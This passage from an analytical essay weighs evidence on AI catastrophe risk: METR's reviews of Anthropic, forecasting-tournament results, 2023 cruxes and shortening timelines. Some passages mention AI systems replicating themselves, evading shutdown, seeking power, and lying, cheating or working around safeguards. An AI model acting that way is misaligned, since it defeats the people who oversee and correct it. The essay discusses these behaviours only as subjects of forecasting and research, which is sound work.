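We can't learn from the October review how much access to internal evidence changes people's views, because Jurkovic and colleagues did not record an estimate before they opened the internal report. The withheld examples changed their opinion of the monitoring, but we don't know whether they changed their estimate of the risk. Words like "low" make such a change harder to detect, because "low" could mean 0.1% to one person and 3% to another. A reviewer could move from one figure to the other without changing the published verdict.

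There were also only three reviewers, all writing for one organisation. In September, before their review appeared in October, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not independent enough to check the company. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The review is harsher than I'd expect from reviewers who wanted to please Anthropic. But people who move in the same circles may share assumptions without noticing, so METR's agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence than the same verdict from someone who had expected the risk to be high. By the same reasoning, METR's criticisms deserve more weight.

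Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. We can't know whether they would have written anything differently without the veto.

Readers can't check whether they would draw the same lesson from the withheld examples. They can treat METR's opinion as evidence, as the agreement theorems recommend, but how much they should change their minds depends on how much they trust METR. Giving a few reviewers access may therefore replace a disagreement about a company with one about its reviewers. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence itself, because she thinks nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

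More access has not removed every disagreement either. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', though those terms did not apply to the October review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different sections of the August report, so comparing them can't show what difference the extra access made.

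### Estimates before and after access

A better design would use reviewers who disagree, for example three people who expect to find serious danger and three who expect to find none. All six would read the public version of a report, give a probability for each of its main claims and for catastrophe, and predict what the withheld material contained. They would answer again after reading the internal version, and a third time after questioning the company's staff. The people who wrote the report would also give probabilities.

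Suppose a worried reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe from the models in question at 3% after reading the public version, and at 1% after reading the internal one. A sceptical reviewer goes from 0.1% to 0.03%. Both gave the withheld material a likelihood ratio of about 1/3, so their remaining disagreement comes from something other than how they read it. If the sceptic had instead gone up to 0.3%, a ratio of 3, the two would have taken the same material as evidence in opposite directions. If the report's authors were at 0.5%, access to the internal version would have closed about 60% of the log-odds gap between them and the worried reviewer.

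The predictions would show whether the public version had given a fair impression. If both groups of reviewers found the withheld material worse than they had predicted, outsiders would have a reason to lower their opinion of the public version, even without ever seeing that material.

A company could publish all these numbers without revealing secrets, but it would have to agree to do so before anyone saw the results. Otherwise it could release the estimates when access had reassured the reviewers and withhold them when it hadn't. As a control group, a few more reviewers should read only the public version and answer on the same dates.

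The organisers would also need to keep finding new people, because someone who has worked inside a company for months can't give an uninformed estimate of its next model. Evaluators with employee-like access could therefore supply only the later answers.

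## What events since 2022 did to the disagreement

Most of the important evidence about AI since 2022 has been public. Sceptics and worried people could all use ChatGPT, watch test scores rise and read about the gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad. The past four years are therefore a little like an experiment that gives everyone the same evidence, although nobody checked that people read it and there was no control group. If sceptics gave low estimates of the danger in 2022 mainly because they hadn't seen what AI could do, those estimates should have risen since.

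### Experts expected more of the progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had known answers. Four were about tests of AI ability, on which both groups had expected slower progress. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group assigned to the results AI later achieved.

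| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The last column works like a likelihood ratio for whom to trust about AI progress. All four results largely reflect one fact, that language models improved unexpectedly fast, so the right overall ratio is probably closer to the 2 to 4 that any single result gives. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, and an observer who had trusted both groups equally should then strongly favour the experts, but multiplying is valid only if the results are independent.

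Experts may also have done better than superforecasters on AI just because they expected more change. The same tendency made them less accurate on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

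### What the missing correlation means

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. If the most accurate quarter of participants had put the risk of extinction ten times higher than the least accurate quarter, a government that couldn't judge the arguments itself would have had some reason to side with the worried participants. The actual results give it no reason to favour either side, but they don't suggest that both sides are equally likely to be right or that the truth lies in the middle.

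These results are also only weak evidence that forecasting skill doesn't carry over to long-range questions. Thirty-eight answers is a small sample for measuring anyone's skill, and many had nothing to do with AI. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. Someone could score well on those by assuming the world would carry on as before, which is the assumption the two sides dispute about AI.

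The four AI results are more relevant, and they favour the more worried group. But they cover only AI's capabilities, and the groups disagreed more about the consequences. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Asking the same people again

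The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that can directly measure how people change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

In mid-2025 the panel estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17.

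Both groups moved in the same direction, and the group that had expected less moved further, as we would expect if an information gap were closing. The institute hadn't picked these people for extreme answers, so their answers were less likely to drift back towards the middle than those in the 2023 collaboration. But it had published the first round of results, so some superforecasters may have deferred to the experts. Most people also changed their answers little, with 74% staying within one level of their first answer.

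The groups now also largely agree about when general AI will arrive. General AI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically important non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. In 2022 the tournament's two groups were 14 years apart, though the system was defined differently.

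Superforecasters even expected faster progress than experts on one measure. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected this to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups predicted about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes by 8 May.

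None of this measures danger, because AI could transform society for better or worse. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. The groups may be coming to agree on how much AI will matter but still disagree about how good or bad its effects will be.

### Estimates of catastrophe in 2026

In May and June 2026, the panel's experts forecast the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers for two scenarios, one in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their estimates without either condition, along with the answers of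 four leading AI models that the institute asked nearly the same question. The table shows these estimates beside the tournament's figures.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe (median) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
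| Panel experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half the 2022 figure. In log-odds, it is about halfway between the figures from the tournament's experts and its superforecasters. The 2022 figures came from about 30 specialists in AI, while the panel is a different group that also includes economists and policy researchers, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The newer question may also exclude disasters in which AI played only an indirect part. Still, the comparison gives no sign that four years of rapid progress made experts as a whole much more worried.

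The institute's summary doesn't give the superforecasters' answers to this question, so it can't show whether the gap over catastrophe has narrowed as the gap over impact did. It does compare the groups on a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%, so superforecasters clearly don't think AI is harmless. If they still give much lower estimates for the worst outcomes, it is probably for the reason they gave when they read Carlsmith's report, that people will contain the damage before it spreads.

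The experts' conditional answers also suggest that different expectations about the speed of progress could explain only part of the disagreement. Suppose two people accept the experts' figures of 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress, and ignore anything in between. If one thinks rapid progress is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely, their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 are 9.2% and 2.8%. That is about a threefold difference, compared with the 167-fold difference between the two groups' final medians in 2023.

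In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would make governments act before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith and Soares had the same disagreement in 2021, and it remains unsettled.

The four AI models were presumably trained on much of the same text, yet their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their median for 2100 was more than twice the experts'. One AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July 2026, but nobody knows how far a good forecasting record, human or AI, carries over to unprecedented events.

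The next wave, which ran until July 2026, covered benefits and added no new forecasts of danger. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. So the experts expect rapid progress to bring both longer lives and a higher risk of catastrophe.

### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

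Participants in the 2023 collaboration wrote down how particular events would change their estimates. Most of their questions close around 2030 and can't resolve "no" before then, though some could resolve "yes" early. None of the strongest cruxes appears to have resolved "yes" by December 2026.

| Question from 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Open. METR's October review still rated the risk from Anthropic's models as low, mainly because of their limited capabilities |
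| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Open until 2030 |
| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts extinction risk at 5% or more | Needs a new survey in 2030 |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause human extinction is over 90% likely to exist by 2100 | Needs a new panel in 2030 |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Has not happened |
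| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Open. A panel chosen by the concerned group will judge |
| AI deliberately swings an election without anyone directing it to | Open |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | Open, but one minor incident might be enough for a "yes" |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | Open. In June 2026, the expert panel still treated the first major AI disaster as a future event |
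| The US government requires testing before release | Open |
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year | Open until 2070 |

The question about testing shows how easily a relevant event can fall outside a forecast's wording. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was a forceful intervention, but it did not require testing. It also didn't count towards a panel question about governments restricting an AI system's initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

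One event on the 2023 list, AI solving novel mathematical problems, has happened in substance. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes how far AI has come since. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Whether this formally settles the 2023 question depends on its exact terms, but the progress is far greater than most people expected.

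Yet both groups had said that it would barely affect their estimates of catastrophe. If AI solved such problems, the concerned group's median would be 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%, the same as their medians at the end of the project. Ngo and Yudkowsky had likewise agreed in 2021 that superhuman mathematics could come before AI became uncontrollable. So evidence can be public, surprising and accepted by everyone without bringing estimates of danger closer together.

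Much of the evidence that AI systems misbehave has the same limitation. Another 2023 question was whether four peer-reviewed studies in different fields would show AI models pursuing the sub-goals that instrumental convergence predicts, such as acquiring resources. The median person on each side wouldn't have changed their estimate. One concerned participant thought such behaviour was too easy to demonstrate to be informative, and a sceptic thought it would just make people unwilling to trust AI to act on its own.

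A lack of evidence should also have changed some minds. In 2023 Yael, the concerned participant in the median pair, put the chance of METR's possible finding at 31.5% by the end of 2030. If Yael thought the finding was equally likely at any time in that period, three and a half years without it should have reduced that chance to about 18%. Yael's estimated chance of catastrophe should then have fallen from 22.9% to about 21.4%, based on Yael's own conditional forecasts. But Yael quite likely expected the finding to come late in the decade, given how fast AI was improving, in which case the fall should be smaller.

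Participants' own figures imply these changes, but people don't always change their minds as they predict. The 2023 report has no later estimates, so to check, the organisers would have to ask the same 22 people again, and also ask what they thought had changed their minds.

### Shorter timelines and the size of the danger

Some forecasters now expect powerful AI much sooner than they did before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The authors now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI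 from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

A year earlier, three of the *AI 2027* authors had moved their dates for strong AGI later, to between 2030 and 2035. The recent change rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That estimate is relevant to the main dispute in the 2025 joint statement, but Kapoor and Narayanan could accept it and still expect real-world limits to slow what follows.

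The record since 2025 favours people who expected fast progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that the leaders of AI companies overestimated it only slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

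Expecting powerful AI sooner may barely change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI is 90% likely to arrive this century and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Their overall estimate is 18%. If they become certain that it will arrive in 2028, the estimate rises only to 20%, unless they also think the early date leaves too little time to prepare. A sceptic who puts the danger from powerful AI at 0.1% would stay close to 0.1%. In 2023 both groups already thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so shorter timelines affect their disagreement mainly by leaving less time to prepare.

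How well people use that time depends on politics and institutions, which good technology forecasters may not understand any better than other people. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions held up well, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering and AI agents that work in teams, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Extending past trends works well for forecasting computing power, but there is no similar trend for forecasting how a government will react to a frightening new model.

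These forecasters therefore deserve more trust on when AI will reach a given ability than on whether society will cope. A sceptic could accept every new date from the AI Futures Project and still expect governments and companies to respond well.

### Waiting for evidence that everyone accepts

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) asks whether people will agree about AI risk in time. She compares science to a court, which excludes some useful evidence, such as rumours about the defendant, to guard against bias. Science is slow for similar reasons, but it can produce evidence strong enough to outweigh people's different priors. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide emissions, and Cotra estimates that scientific consensus took about another 80 years.

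She thinks that with AI, this caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. METR ran a randomised trial that found early-2025 AI tools slightly slowed experienced programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, the original design no longer worked. The tools had become so useful that some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their usual tasks without AI.

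Cotra nevertheless has some sympathy for an opposing argument. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast extinction from AI with risks that people can calculate. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and astronomers can work out an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction from AI has neither comparable past cases nor an established theory. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are subjective guesses, and that governments should not use them to justify costly restrictions. Cotra strongly disagrees with them about the danger, but she fears that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

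The tournament's results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because accuracy on short-range questions hasn't shown whose long-range estimates to trust. But the danger could still be large even if the estimates are unreliable. A government that does nothing because it distrusts every estimate still accepts whatever risk exists, and that may be a mistake.

Cotra's hope has a different weakness, which is that evidence can outweigh different priors only if people roughly agree about what it means. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that without such agreement, even unlimited evidence may not be enough. Cotra points out that people once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them work without supervision, and that everyone now knows the answers. Those questions were about what people would do, so anyone could see the answers once people had done it.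 It is harder to observe safely whether a much more capable AI would try to take control and succeed.

Her example of agents that lie, cheat and work around safeguards shows the difficulty. Thousands of such cases are public. A worried reader may see early signs of goals nobody intended, while a sceptic may see faults that developers are finding while they are still easy to fix. More such cases would be consistent with both readings.

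Cotra, however, hopes for something more modest than agreement about extinction. She thinks researchers could reach enough consensus to support serious technical standards before it is too late, and that faster AI progress may also speed up the research. Two people could agree that developers must test for a certain behaviour, and agree on what should happen if a model fails, even if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.1%.
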